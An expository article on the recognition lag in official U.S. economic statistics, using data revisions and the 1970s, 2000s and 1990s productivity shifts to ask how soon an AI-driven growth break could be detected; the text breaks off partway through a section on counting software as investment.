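# How Late Official Statistics Recognize Economic Turning Points, and What This Means for Spotting an AI-Driven Break

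## How official figures on growth, jobs and productivity are made and revised

Government agencies estimate a country's output, employment and productivity from surveys, tax records and other sources. Economists use these official statistics to find turning points, the dates when a recession begins or ends or when an economy's long-run growth rate shifts. The agencies publish their first estimates some weeks after the period they cover and revise them for years, so official data or an official body can establish a turning point only after a delay, called the recognition lag. This lag has ranged from months to years for past recessions and shifts in productivity growth, and it would affect how soon anyone could tell from the official figures that artificial intelligence had changed an economy's growth rate.

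Some corrections come very late. Jacobs and van Norden (2010), in *Lessons from the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity*, tracked successive estimates of growth in American output per hour over the five years up to April 1974 and found that some of the largest revisions came more than 20 years afterwards. Economists call a data series as it stood on a given past date a vintage. Real-time data are the vintages that were available at the time, as opposed to today's revised figures.

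### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), an agency of the Commerce Department, estimates GDP by adding up spending on those goods and services. BEA also estimates gross domestic income (GDI) by adding up the incomes that the same production generates, such as wages and profits. Every dollar spent on output is income for someone, so GDP and GDI should be equal. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) explains that the two estimates differ because BEA bases them on largely different source data. BEA publishes the difference as the "statistical discrepancy".

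Growth rates usually refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. American agencies report quarterly growth as an annualized rate, meaning how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Quarterly growth of just under 0.3 percent becomes 1.1 percent when annualized. Annualizing also magnifies errors. If BEA underestimates one quarter's output by 0.25 percent and gets the previous quarter right, its annualized growth rate will be about one percentage point too low.

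Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP), which older sources call multifactor productivity, is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it excludes growth that comes from working more hours or installing more machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the Labor Department, publishes both. TFP growth is essentially output growth minus input growth. In March 2025, BLS estimated that private business output grew 2.9 percent in 2024 and combined inputs grew 1.6 percent, which left 1.3 percent for TFP. That December, BLS (2025) raised output growth to 3.0 percent and lowered input growth to 1.4 percent, and TFP growth became 1.5 percent (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding). Each revision was small, but both raised TFP growth, so their effects added together.

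### One quarter of GDP

BEA publishes an advance estimate of each quarter's GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate after about 60 days and a third after about 90. *Gross Domestic Product, First Quarter 2023 (Advance Estimate)* (BEA, 2023), released on April 27, reported annualized growth of 1.1 percent and included a notice that the source data were incomplete or open to further revision.

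Every advance estimate is partly a projection. Fixler and colleagues describe how BEA long had little information on the third month of the quarter when it made this estimate, so it projected that month's foreign trade, inventories and construction, among other items. In 2015 and 2016 the Census Bureau began to provide early figures on trade and on wholesale and retail inventories, and since 2017 early results from its services survey have reached BEA in time for the second estimate. These data did much to reduce revisions, and the average change in nominal GDP growth from the advance to the third estimate fell from 0.70 percentage points in 2010–2014 to 0.39 in 2015–2019.

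BEA's *US real GDP increased 1.3% in the first quarter of 2023* (2023), the second estimate, published on May 25, raised the growth rate slightly. In the third estimate, BEA added $43.5 billion to the quarter's output in current dollars, on a total of $26.53 trillion. This correction of 0.16 percent equals roughly two thirds of a percentage point of growth when annualized.

Each September, BEA also updates several earlier years of its figures using more complete data that arrive later. About every five years it makes a comprehensive revision, which can change definitions and methods and revise decades of data. During the comprehensive revision of September 2023, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised Estimate)*, released on September 28, put growth in the first quarter of that year at 2.2 percent, twice the advance estimate from five months earlier. That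 figure could still change again, because according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County*, the update of September 30, 2026 could revise every quarter from the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026.

BEA's *GDP and the Economy* (2023), from October of that year, shows weaker growth on the income side in the same quarter, with real GDI rising by only 0.5 percent. The average of GDP and GDI growth, which BEA publishes as a supplementary measure, was 1.4 percent. The official figures available that autumn could therefore support either answer to whether the American economy had nearly stalled at the start of the year.

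A change of 1.1 points between the first figure and a later one is ordinary. For 1999 to 2022, Fixler and colleagues found a mean absolute revision (the average size of a revision, regardless of direction) of 1.21 points between the advance estimate of real GDP growth and the latest one. Upward and downward revisions canceled out, averaging zero. Less than half of the movement comes in the first three months. BEA (2026) puts the average change between the advance and third estimates at 0.52 points for 2000 to 2024, and finds that it has more than halved since 2010–2014.

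BEA considers its early estimates reliable. By one of its tests, they get the direction of change in real GDP right 95 percent of the time (BEA 2023). This is a lenient test, since the economy grows in most quarters and always guessing "up" would also score well. The timing of errors in the advance estimates matters more for dating turning points, and the errors that Fixler and colleagues name cluster around those points. They occurred in the recovery from the high-tech bust of the early 2000s and in the first quarters of the Great Recession of 2007–2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

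### Jobs

BLS surveys employers every month about how many people are on their payrolls. It usually publishes the count on the first Friday of the following month and revises it in each of the next two months as more answers come in. BLS also compiles a fuller count, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, from unemployment insurance records. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, report that it covers 97 percent of employment.

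The fuller count, from insurance records, arrives months after the survey figures. In late August 2026, the survey figures ran through July 2026, but the insurance records ran only through December 2025 (Berger 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*). Once a year, BLS resets the survey's job count for March to match these records, a correction called the benchmark revision. The one for March 2026 is due in early February 2027. BLS spreads the correction evenly over the preceding year, so in Berger's illustration, a revision of 960,000 jobs would change job growth in each month from April 2025 to March 2026 by 80,000. The correction for April 2025 therefore comes 21 months late. Spreading the correction evenly can also misdate a turn. If employers began to cut jobs in October and the survey missed it, the benchmark revision would get the year's total right but place part of the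 loss in the previous spring and summer.

The insurance records are also not certain to be the better source. Berger notes that the main problem in the preceding year's revision was that the same firms had given different job counts to the survey and to the insurance system, and nobody knows for sure which counts were right. The usual explanation for benchmark revisions is instead that the survey's sample drifts as firms open and close.

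### Productivity

BLS calculates quarterly productivity using output data from BEA and hours data mostly from its own payroll survey. The figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which is about three quarters of GDP. They exclude government, most nonprofits and private households because statisticians estimate output there mainly from inputs, so the ratio of output to inputs would mean little. BLS publishes its first estimate within 40 days of the end of the quarter, revises it 30 days later and revises it again 60 days after that. Each estimate combines data at different stages of revision. For example, the February figure for the fourth quarter uses the advance estimate of GDP with the third count of jobs for October, the second for November and the first for December.

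| Figure | First estimate | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDP (quarterly) | About 30 days after the quarter | After about 60 and 90 days; every September; comprehensive revision about every five years |
| GDI (quarterly) | About 60 days after the quarter (90 for fourth quarters) | Up to about five months after the quarter; then together with GDP |
| Payroll jobs (monthly) | Usually the first Friday after the month | In the next two months; benchmark revision every February |
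| Labor productivity (quarterly) | Within 40 days of the quarter's end | 30 days later, and 60 days after that; then whenever output or hours change |
| TFP (yearly) | March of the next year, for 2024 | December of the next year, for 2024 |

Productivity growth is approximately output growth minus growth in hours. Glaser and colleagues give averages for the 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015, which show how the two sets of revisions combine. In annualized percentages:

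First estimates: 2.52 − 0.36 = 2.16

Five years later: 1.99 − 0.15 = 1.84

Output growth fell by 0.53 points and growth in hours fell by 0.21. Fewer hours for a given output mean higher productivity, so the fall in hours growth offset part of the fall in output growth. Productivity growth fell by the difference, 0.32 points, from 2.18% to 1.86% in the exact calculation.

Single quarters can be revised by much more than the average. Glaser and colleagues compared each quarter's first estimate with the estimate 40 releases later, about five years on, by which time the average revision had leveled off. This gives every quarter the same time to settle, whereas in a comparison with today's data, older quarters would have been revised many more times than recent ones. The mean revision to annualized productivity growth was −0.32 points, the same loss as in the subtraction above, but the mean absolute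 revision was 1.64 points, nearly as large as the average growth rate. A range that contains the five-year figure nine times in ten is 7.1 points wide, so productivity may still have fallen in a quarter when the first estimate showed 2 percent growth.

Revisions to productivity growth came mainly from output growth, whose revisions had a standard deviation of 2.13 percentage points, against 0.90 for hours. Estimates of hours settled after about two years, once they had been through the benchmark revisions, and estimates of output after about five. Estimates for first quarters and recession quarters were revised most. In an extreme case outside the sample, BLS revised productivity growth for the first quarter of 2020 from −2.5 percent to −0.9 percent and then to −0.3 percent. The revisions were large because most of the pandemic's layoffs came after the weeks that BLS surveys covered, so the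 agency had to estimate the lost hours from unemployment claims.

Jacobs and van Norden explain why revisions can be small relative to movements in output but large relative to movements in productivity. Output and employment tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them varies much less than either. They divided the sum of squared revisions to each series by the sum of its squared deviations from its average. For annual growth, the ratio was 0.19 for output and 0.09 for employment, but 0.94 for output per worker, which means the revisions to productivity growth were almost as large as its movements.

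Glaser and colleagues used two standard tests to examine whether data users could correct for revisions in advance. A revision is "news" if nobody could have predicted it from the earlier estimate, as one would expect if the agency had fully used the information it had. A revision removes "noise" if it is unrelated to the final figure, as when the earlier estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Revisions in the first months passed the test for news, but those between the last of the early estimates and the five-year mark failed both tests.

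Glaser and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of revisions to how BEA makes them. In the first months, BEA replaces projections with actual data, so its estimates approach a fixed target. In its annual and comprehensive revisions, it also changes sources, methods and concepts, which moves the target. With 64 quarters of data, passing such a test means only that there is no clear evidence of predictability. Even so, the early revisions to productivity growth were practically no help in predicting the size or direction of the later ones.

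### Four sources of delay

Publication lag, the time between the end of a period and the first official estimate for it, is the simplest source of delay. It is short for GDP and labor productivity, but it used to be long for TFP. Jacobs and van Norden noted that in October 2010 the latest TFP figure for American manufacturing was for 2007.

The next revisions come from better data, as tax records and full counts replace samples and projections. Large revisions of this kind are evidence of large errors in the first estimates, but small revisions are not evidence that the first estimates were accurate. Jacobs and van Norden found in earlier work that Italy revised its productivity data much less than the United States did. One explanation they suggest is that more of the errors in the Italian data stay uncorrected.

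Revisions that come from changed definitions are different, because the first estimate may have been a good measure of output as it was then defined. In its 2013 comprehensive revision, BEA began to count research and development, and artistic originals such as films and books, as investment and therefore as output. Glaser and colleagues calculate that this raised the level of GDP in 2011 by 3.1 percent but average growth from 1995 to 2011 by only 0.17 percentage points a year. They found that revisions to growth in single quarters ranged from −2.43 to +2.54 points. Some economists discount such changes as bookkeeping, but Jacobs and van Norden argue that they matter because agencies mostly change definitions to get closer to what users meant by output all along. On that view, the growth that the old definitions left out was real but missing from the official figures at the time.

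Even if BEA and BLS never revised a figure, economists would still be late to recognize changes in trend growth because they need hindsight, meaning what later data reveal about an earlier period's trend. Trend growth is the underlying rate once short-run swings are removed, and economists can only estimate it. A strong year may be the start of a faster trend or a passing swing, and often only data from the following years can show which. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) gives an example from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget. The office first estimated trend TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2 percent, later lowered the estimate to 0.6 percent, and raised it to 3.0 percent in March 2021. Over the same years, the official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed close to 3.0 percent. Goto and colleagues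 infer that the office had changed its view of how much of that growth was a cyclical swing.

They also estimated how much each source contributes, using a statistical model that splits productivity growth into trend and cycle and allows for revisions. The benchmark is the uncertainty about a year's trend (the variance of the estimation error) before any data for that year exist. For labor productivity, the first official estimate reduced this uncertainty to 81 percent of the benchmark, all later revisions of that year's figure reduced it to 67 percent, and data for the following years, up to twelve years on, reduced it to 26 percent. For TFP, the corresponding figures were 87, 78 and 36 percent. Data for later years therefore reduced the uncertainty more than the first estimate and all its revisions combined. The exact shares depend on the model, which assumes that the trend drifts a little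 every year, but the ordering implies that much of the recognition lag would remain even if measurement were prompt and perfect.

### Averaging over several years

Errors in quarterly growth rates partly cancel when growth is averaged over a longer period. If BEA overstates the level of output in only one quarter, growth into that quarter is too high and growth out of it is too low, and the two errors cancel over the whole period. Independent errors also tend to offset each other. Glaser and colleagues found that revisions to quarterly productivity growth had a standard deviation of 2.17 points. If those revisions were independent, the average over *n* quarters would have a standard deviation of 2.17/√*n*, or about 1.1 points over one year and 0.5 over five. Jacobs and van Norden found similar figures for the nonfarm business sector in vintages from 1968 to 2010. Revisions had a standard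 deviation of 1.2 points for growth over one year and 2.0 points for cumulative growth over five years, or 0.4 points a year.

Averaging over more quarters does not shrink an error that they all share, such as the mean revision of −0.32 points between 2000 and 2015. Analysts cannot simply adjust new figures by this amount, because in the older vintages that Jacobs and van Norden studied, revisions raised five-year growth by an average of about 0.3 points a year.

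Averaging over five years makes revisions smaller, but productivity growth also varies less over five-year periods than over single years. The typical revision was 0.68 of the standard deviation of five-year growth, compared with 0.71 for one-year growth. A five-year average gives a more accurate growth rate than a one-year figure, but in these data it was hardly better for detecting whether growth had differed between periods.

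## The productivity slowdowns that began around 1973 and 2004

American productivity growth fell by about half in the early 1970s, but the government's economists did not lower their estimate of the trend to match until 1979. When growth fell again in the mid-2000s, most forecasters took even longer to adjust.

### The slowdown after 1973

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew about 3 percent a year through the mid-1960s and 1.5 percent a year in the 1970s. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023) estimates that potential output, the amount an economy can produce at a high but sustainable rate of labor and capital use, grew 2.3 percent a year per member of the labor force in 1950–1973 and only 0.7 percent in 1974–1981. Growth in total potential output slowed much less, from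 4.0 to 3.2 percent, because the labor force was growing faster, so GDP alone would have shown only about half of the slowdown.

Economists still disagree about when the first slowdown began. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2014) finds a structural break, a lasting change in average growth, in the second quarter of 1973. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) places the start in the late 1960s.

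The best record of what official forecasters believed comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president and publishes a report early each year. Edge and colleagues collected its estimates of trend productivity growth, and Orphanides collected the official assumptions about the growth of potential output.

| Year | Trend productivity growth (% a year) | Growth of potential output (% a year) |
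|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 1976 | No estimate | 3.75 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Both columns fall by 1.3 points, so the council's lower estimate of productivity growth can account for the whole cut in potential growth. Academic economists revised their views at about the same pace. Edge and colleagues find that a consensus began to form only in the late 1970s, and that Perry, who studied the question, was still very optimistic in 1977. Looking back from about 1980, Gordon, Okun and Stein listed the causes and cures of the slowdown as one of the two central supply issues in macroeconomics. If recognition is dated to the council's estimate of early 1979, the lag was more than five and a half years from a turning point in the second quarter of 1973, or about ten years if growth had already turned in the late 1960s.

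The assumed trend was the main reason for the delay. Output had grown 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, so a potential growth rate of 4.3 percent seemed plausible in 1970. Peter Clark, who worked on the council's estimates, recalled in 1979 that research from 1964 to 1974 had produced "very little disagreement about the estimates themselves". This view came into doubt when inflation accelerated in 1973 while output was supposedly well below potential. The council lowered its estimates in January 1974, but the energy crisis and a recession that lasted into early 1975 then made it extremely hard to tell a weaker trend from a cyclical slump. It began a full review only in 1976 and published the result in January 1977, cutting its estimate of potential output for 1976 by four percentage points.

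Early data made productivity growth look weaker than revised data do, so overly favorable early figures do not explain the delay in recognizing the slowdown. Edge and colleagues estimated the trend from the figures available each January, using a simple rule that moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new year's growth. For January 1976, the rule gave a trend of 1.7 percent with the figures available then and 2.3 percent with the figures as revised by 2004. The early figures therefore pointed to a slowdown three years before the council adopted 1.5 percent.

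That signal was shaky, however, because a year later the rule's estimate was back at 2.0 percent. Benati (2007), whose work Jacobs and van Norden review, concluded that statistical estimates would most likely have missed the slowdown in real time, and he did not even allow for data revisions. Even with data through 2003, Edge and colleagues' test for a single break in nonfarm productivity growth could reject the hypothesis of no break only at about the 10 percent level, short of the usual 5 percent standard. The faster growth of the late 1990s probably weakened this test, since a single break cannot easily fit two shifts in opposite directions.

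### Real-time output gaps and inflation

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below potential output. Central banks raise interest rates when they think output is above potential and cut them when they think it is below. Officials who assume potential is still growing at its old rate will mistake a weaker trend for idle capacity and respond with low interest rates.

Orphanides used government publications of the time to reconstruct the official estimates of the output gap for each quarter from late 1968 to 1979, and compared them with the gap calculated from data available in October 1999. The original estimates placed output too far below potential, by about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975.

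Part of the error in the estimated output gap came from the output figures. In early 1975, published data showed three percentage points less growth over the previous three years than the 1999 data do, and Orphanides calculates that such errors could explain up to five points of the error in that year's gap. The rest came from estimates of potential output. The council had overestimated its growth and assumed that unemployment could fall to 4 percent without raising inflation. CBO later put this "natural rate" of unemployment at about 6 percent for the early 1970s. By a rule of thumb then in use, each point of unemployment above the natural rate meant about three points of lost output, so a two-point error in the natural rate meant an error of about six points in the output gap.

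To work out what such errors would do to interest rates, Orphanides used a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It recommends a setting for the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, controls:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

Here 2 percent is both the inflation target and the normal interest rate after inflation. If officials estimate the gap ten points too low, the recommended rate falls by five points. Taylor had applied his formula to revised data and found that the Federal Reserve kept rates too low throughout the 1970s, which suggested that the formula would have prevented the inflation. Orphanides found that with real-time data, the formula's recommendations were close to the rates the Federal Reserve set.

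The formula also shows how much inflation a lasting error can produce. Suppose output is at potential but officials believe it is 6 percent below. At 2 percent inflation, they set the interest rate three points below normal, which stimulates spending and pushes inflation up. The rate returns to normal only when inflation reaches 8 percent, because the inflation term, ½ × (8 − 2), then offsets the imagined gap, ½ × 6.

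Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, repeated the exercise with the forecasts Federal Reserve staff prepared for policy meetings. The staff's unemployment forecasts were right on average, but their inflation forecasts were about one percentage point too low. A simple real-time estimate of the natural rate of unemployment was more than one point too low. In a version of Taylor's formula based on unemployment, setting the natural rate one point too low has the same effect as setting the inflation target three points too high.

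Minutes from the time show officials reasoning in this way. In August 1970, with inflation above 4 percent, the Federal Reserve's policy committee split six to six over whether to ease further. One governor argued for easing because the staff's projections implied that output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, and the committee eased. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the decade, later named the productivity slowdown and the higher natural rate of unemployment as two major causes of the inflation. Herbert Stein, of the Council of Economic Advisers, called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate the council's most serious error under President Nixon. Both men had reason to blame an honest misjudgment rather than something less flattering, but the minutes predate the worst of the inflation.

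By 1976, policymakers may have stopped trusting the official gap. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate about two points above what the formula recommended that year. Orphanides points out that the formula would have recommended the Fed's actual rate if the gap had been four points smaller, which is exactly the size of the correction the council published in January 1977. Published projections can therefore lag behind what their users believe.

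### Oil prices and the Federal Reserve's aims

In a related paper, Orphanides called misperceptions of productive capacity the primary underlying cause of the 1970s inflation. Economists who stress supply shocks, such as jumps in oil prices, give monetary policy a smaller role. Gordon (2005), in *What Caused the Decline in US Business Cycle Volatility?*, argues that inflation stayed low under Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve from 1987, because harmful supply shocks had given way to helpful ones, not because policy had improved.

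The timing of the inflation partly supports both explanations. Inflation had been rising since the mid-1960s, years before the first oil shock of 1973–1974, so oil cannot have started it. But its two peaks above 10 percent, in 1975 and 1980, both followed steep rises in oil prices, and a slowly changing error in estimates of potential output does not explain two separate peaks.

Another objection is that the Federal Reserve's priorities could have let inflation drift upward even with accurate data. King, an economist at Boston University, attributes the rise in inflation to the central bank's wish to keep interest rates smooth and the output gap small. Against this, Orphanides estimated how the Federal Reserve responded to its staff's forecasts and found that it eventually raised the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation, a firm response by modern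 standards. If the inflation target was 2 percent, his estimates imply that policymakers believed the natural rate was 5.1 percent.

The estimates do not establish that the target was 2 percent. With the same coefficients, a central bank that accepted 4 percent inflation and believed in a natural rate of 5.6 percent would have set the same interest rates. In that case, its aims would explain more of the inflation, and its misjudgment of the economy would explain less. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) reexamined whether a rule with a 2 percent target describes policy in the 1970s, using research on full employment that economists had published during the decade. This is a useful check because policymakers could have consulted estimates other than the official gap. The council's own corrections document the misjudgment well, but how much inflation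 it caused is still disputed.

### The slowdown after 2004

Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, as companies invested heavily in computers and software, and then fell again. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, a 2017 study, reports that business output per hour grew by an average of 3.22 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33 percent a year from 2004 to 2015. If the earlier pace had continued, business output in 2015 would have been $2.9 trillion higher, in 2009 dollars.

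Forecasters were at or near their most optimistic just as productivity growth slowed. Edge and colleagues report that in early 2004, CBO expected long-run productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year, and the average respondent in a survey of professional forecasters expected 2.6 percent, the highest figure in that survey since at least 1995. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* reports that in 2005, CBO projected that potential output in the nonfarm business sector would grow 3.43 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but ten years later CBO put growth over the same period at 2.45 percent. The difference amounts to 13.3 percent of the sector's potential output in 2015.

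Fernald dated the mid-2000s slowdown with a test that looks for changes in a series' average growth. Productivity slowed after the fourth quarter of 2003 when calculated from spending data, and after the first quarter of 2006 when calculated from income data. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms were using their workers and machines, slowed in early 2005. All these dates precede the Great Recession, which began at the end of 2007. Goto and colleagues, who use a different model, place the peak in trend growth in output per hour around 2001. They find that estimates based on the data available at the time turned down later than estimates based on the full record.

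Another statistical model, by Kahn and Rich, puts the probability of slow growth by early 2005 at nearly one. But the model allows only two growth rates, fast and slow, and Jacobs and van Norden note that its probabilities can change substantially for several years as new data arrive, so an estimate made in early 2005 might have been less certain. Fernald counts only a few commentators, including himself, who suggested in 2007 and 2008 that productivity might be slowing.

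### How the financial crisis obscured it

Early figures made productivity look too weak in the 1970s but too strong in the 2000s. Fernald (2014) found that almost every revision since 2005 had lowered the path of labor productivity, mostly because BEA had lowered its estimates of output. Until the 2010 revision, productivity appeared to have risen sharply and steadily throughout the recession, so an analyst looking for a slowdown in 2009 would have found the opposite in the official data.

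Once the figures did show weakness, the recession was an obvious explanation. Productivity growth often falls in a slump and recovers afterward, and Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* describes how CBO expected it to do so again. In 2011, CBO was still publishing estimates of the crisis's lasting damage to potential output. As late as 2013, it believed firms were using their workers and machines less fully than in almost any year on record. Fernald measured the same thing from hours per worker, which firms usually raise when they need more output from existing staff, and found little slack left. Like the Council of Economic Advisers in 1975, CBO had assumed too high a trend and counted much of the shortfall as idle capacity.

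The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) lowered its projections in steps. Between January 2007 and February 2014, it cut its projection of potential output in 2017 by 7.3 percent, according to its own summary, quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO’s Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. After another cut, Brookings put the total reduction at about 9 percent and attributed about half of it to a reassessment of trends that had begun before the recession. In 2016, CBO projected that output per member of the labor force would grow less than 1.5 percent a year over the next decade, because it expected some of the past decade's slow growth in total factor productivity to persist.

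Academic opinion changed a little earlier. *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (Fernald 2012) stated in September 2012 that the slowdown had preceded the recession. This was almost nine years after the earliest of Fernald's break dates. A later version found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily, and that housing, finance and natural resources did not account for it. States where house prices had soared and collapsed did not differ enough from other states to support an explanation based on the housing bubble. In September 2014, the economist Brad DeLong wrote that he was coming around to Fernald's conclusion "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" (DeLong 2014). By 2016, Fernald expected long-run GDP growth of only 1.5 to 1.75 percent a year, compared with about 2.75 percent under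 the traditional rule of thumb.

Some economists still blame the recession for the slowdown. Mason notes in *Thank Full Employment, Not AI, for Rising Productivity* that American employment grew 6 percent between 2007 and 2017, exactly as CBO had forecast before the crisis, while GDP ended up 10 percent below forecast. The whole shortfall was in output per worker, which Mason attributes to weak demand. Weak demand may well explain part of the poor growth after 2007. But Fernald found that productivity grew about as slowly in the four years before the recession as in the six years after it began, which Mason's account cannot explain.

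CBO's later estimates also place most of the decline before the crisis. In its 2023 figures, potential output per member of the labor force grew 2.0 percent a year in 1991–2001, 1.4 percent in 2002–2007 and 1.2 percent in 2008–2022.

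## The 1990s productivity revival as the data showed it

American productivity growth revived between the two slowdowns. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) puts growth in nonfarm output per hour at 1.5 percent a year from the end of 1972 to the end of 1994, and at 3.05 percent a year over the next ten years. The official figures showed little sign of the revival in its first two years, and by mid-1996 they showed productivity growth slowing.

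### The official picture in 1996 and 1997

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, *We'd better watch out*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that labor productivity growth had not recovered from the slowdown of the early 1970s, and that TFP growth had fallen from 1.9 percent a year before 1973 to 0.2 percent since, while information-processing equipment's share of equipment spending rose from 22 percent in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997.

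Solow's remark still fitted the data almost ten years later. In February 1997, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (1997) put nonfarm productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 1991 to 1996, but most of it came in 1992, as the economy recovered from a recession. It averaged less than 0.5 percent a year over the next four years. The Spokesman-Review's *Productivity Rose 0.8 Percent In 1996* (1997) called the 1996 gain the best in four years but lackluster, and said economists expected similar growth to continue.

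In 1996 and 1997, forecasters still expected productivity to grow slowly for years. Anderson and Kliesen report that in early 1996 the Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year through 2002, slightly less than the average since 1973. In 1997, CBO projected 1.1 percent for the next decade, and the Princeton economist Alan Blinder also put the trend at 1.1 percent.

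The figures changed a good deal over the next three years. The table gives annual nonfarm productivity growth, in percent, as BLS reported it in five releases.

| Date of release | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 1.1 | | | | |
| February 1997 | 0.3 | 0.8 | | | |
| February 1998 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | | |
| November 1999 | | | 2.0 | 2.8 | |
| March 2000 | | | | | 3.0 |

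The first row comes from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (1996). Figures that BLS published during 1995 had even hinted at an acceleration, but later revisions removed it. For 1996 the error went the other way. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (1998) more than doubled the growth rate for that year, and a simple subtraction of growth in hours from growth in output shows how:

February 1997: 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8

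February 1998: 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9

Nearly half of the correction came from revisions to hours. Employers report the hours they pay for, which include holidays and sick leave, and BLS uses a separate survey to convert them into hours at work. BLS did not include the 1996 survey results in the productivity figures until February 1998.

Revisions to output and hours could also offset each other. By November 1999, BLS had raised its estimates of 1997 growth by 0.8 percentage points for output and 0.6 for hours, so estimated productivity growth rose only from 1.7 to 2.0 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 1999).

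Longer averages show how the trend looked at the time. Each summer BEA revised its recent GDP figures, and Anderson and Kliesen calculated productivity growth over the latest nine quarters after each revision:

| Year of revision | Growth over the latest nine quarters (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.4 |
| 1995 | 1.7 |
| 1996 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | 0.9 |
| 1998 | 2.1 |
| 1999 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 3.3 |

They conclude that the published data first suggested an acceleration in the third quarter of 1997 and clearly supported one by mid-1998. "Clearly" may be too strong. The same average had been higher in 1994, during the recovery from recession, and had dropped to 0.6 percent two years later, so a skeptic in 1998 had good reason to wait. Growth then continued, and it averaged about 2.8 percent a year over 1996–2000. In March 2000, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2000) reported an annualized rate of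 6.4 percent for the final quarter of 1999.

### An understated past and a new trend

Later revisions also changed the years before the revival. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares three vintages of average productivity growth between 1989 and 1995:

| Vintage | Average growth, 1989–1995 (% a year) |
|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0.89 |
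| February 2000 | 1.40 |
| June 2026 | 1.51 |

The difference between the first and last figures adds up to more than 4 percent of output per hour over seven years. Nearly all of those years came before the productivity revival, which is usually dated from 1995. The 1996 vintage therefore understated how fast productivity had been growing under the old trend, and it contained almost no information about the new trend, which had only just begun. Economists nevertheless often cite such numbers as evidence that the official data missed the revival.

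The distinction matters because the two errors have opposite effects on the estimated size of the break. If growth in the early 1990s was faster than people thought, any given growth rate in the late 1990s is a smaller break with the past.

BEA's comprehensive revision of October 28, 1999 shows this well. According to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (1999), it raised average GDP growth in the expansion that began in 1991 from 3.1 to 3.5 percent a year. Seskin, in *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts*, lists real GDP growth for each year before and after the revision, and averaging his figures gives the following rates, in percent a year:

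| | 1989–1995 | 1996–1998 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 2.07 | 3.73 | 1.66 |
| After the revision | 2.49 | 4.17 | 1.68 |

The revision raised GDP growth by about 0.4 percentage points in both periods and left the acceleration unchanged. Because the revision mostly concerned output, its effect on productivity growth should have been similar. BLS raised its estimate of annual nonfarm productivity growth for 1979–1998 from 1.1 to 1.6 percent, and most of that period came before the revival.

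The FRED Blog credits the 1999 revision with bringing the data closer to the productivity acceleration that Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had believed in since 1996. The revision made the 1990s as a whole look more productive, but the older data already showed an acceleration from the early to the late 1990s.

### Software

The most prominent change in 1999 was to count software as investment. BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) explains that BEA had previously done this only if the software came built into a machine. It treated all other software that businesses bought as an input to production, like electricity or paper. This rule mattered less when companies used mainframe computers and bought hardware and software as a bundle. With personal computers, as the St. Louis Fed (1999) points out, they bought more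 of their software separately, so the rule left out a growing share.

To see how the rule affected productivity, suppose an economy consists of an insurer, which sells policies to households, and a software company, which sells programs to the insurer. Prices are constant, and the two companies' total hours worked are the same each year.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
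| Insurance policies | 100 | 102 | 2.0% |
| Software | 10 | 12 | 20.0% |
| GDP, software as an input | 100 | 102 | 2.0% |
| GDP, software as investment | 110 | 114 | 3.6% |

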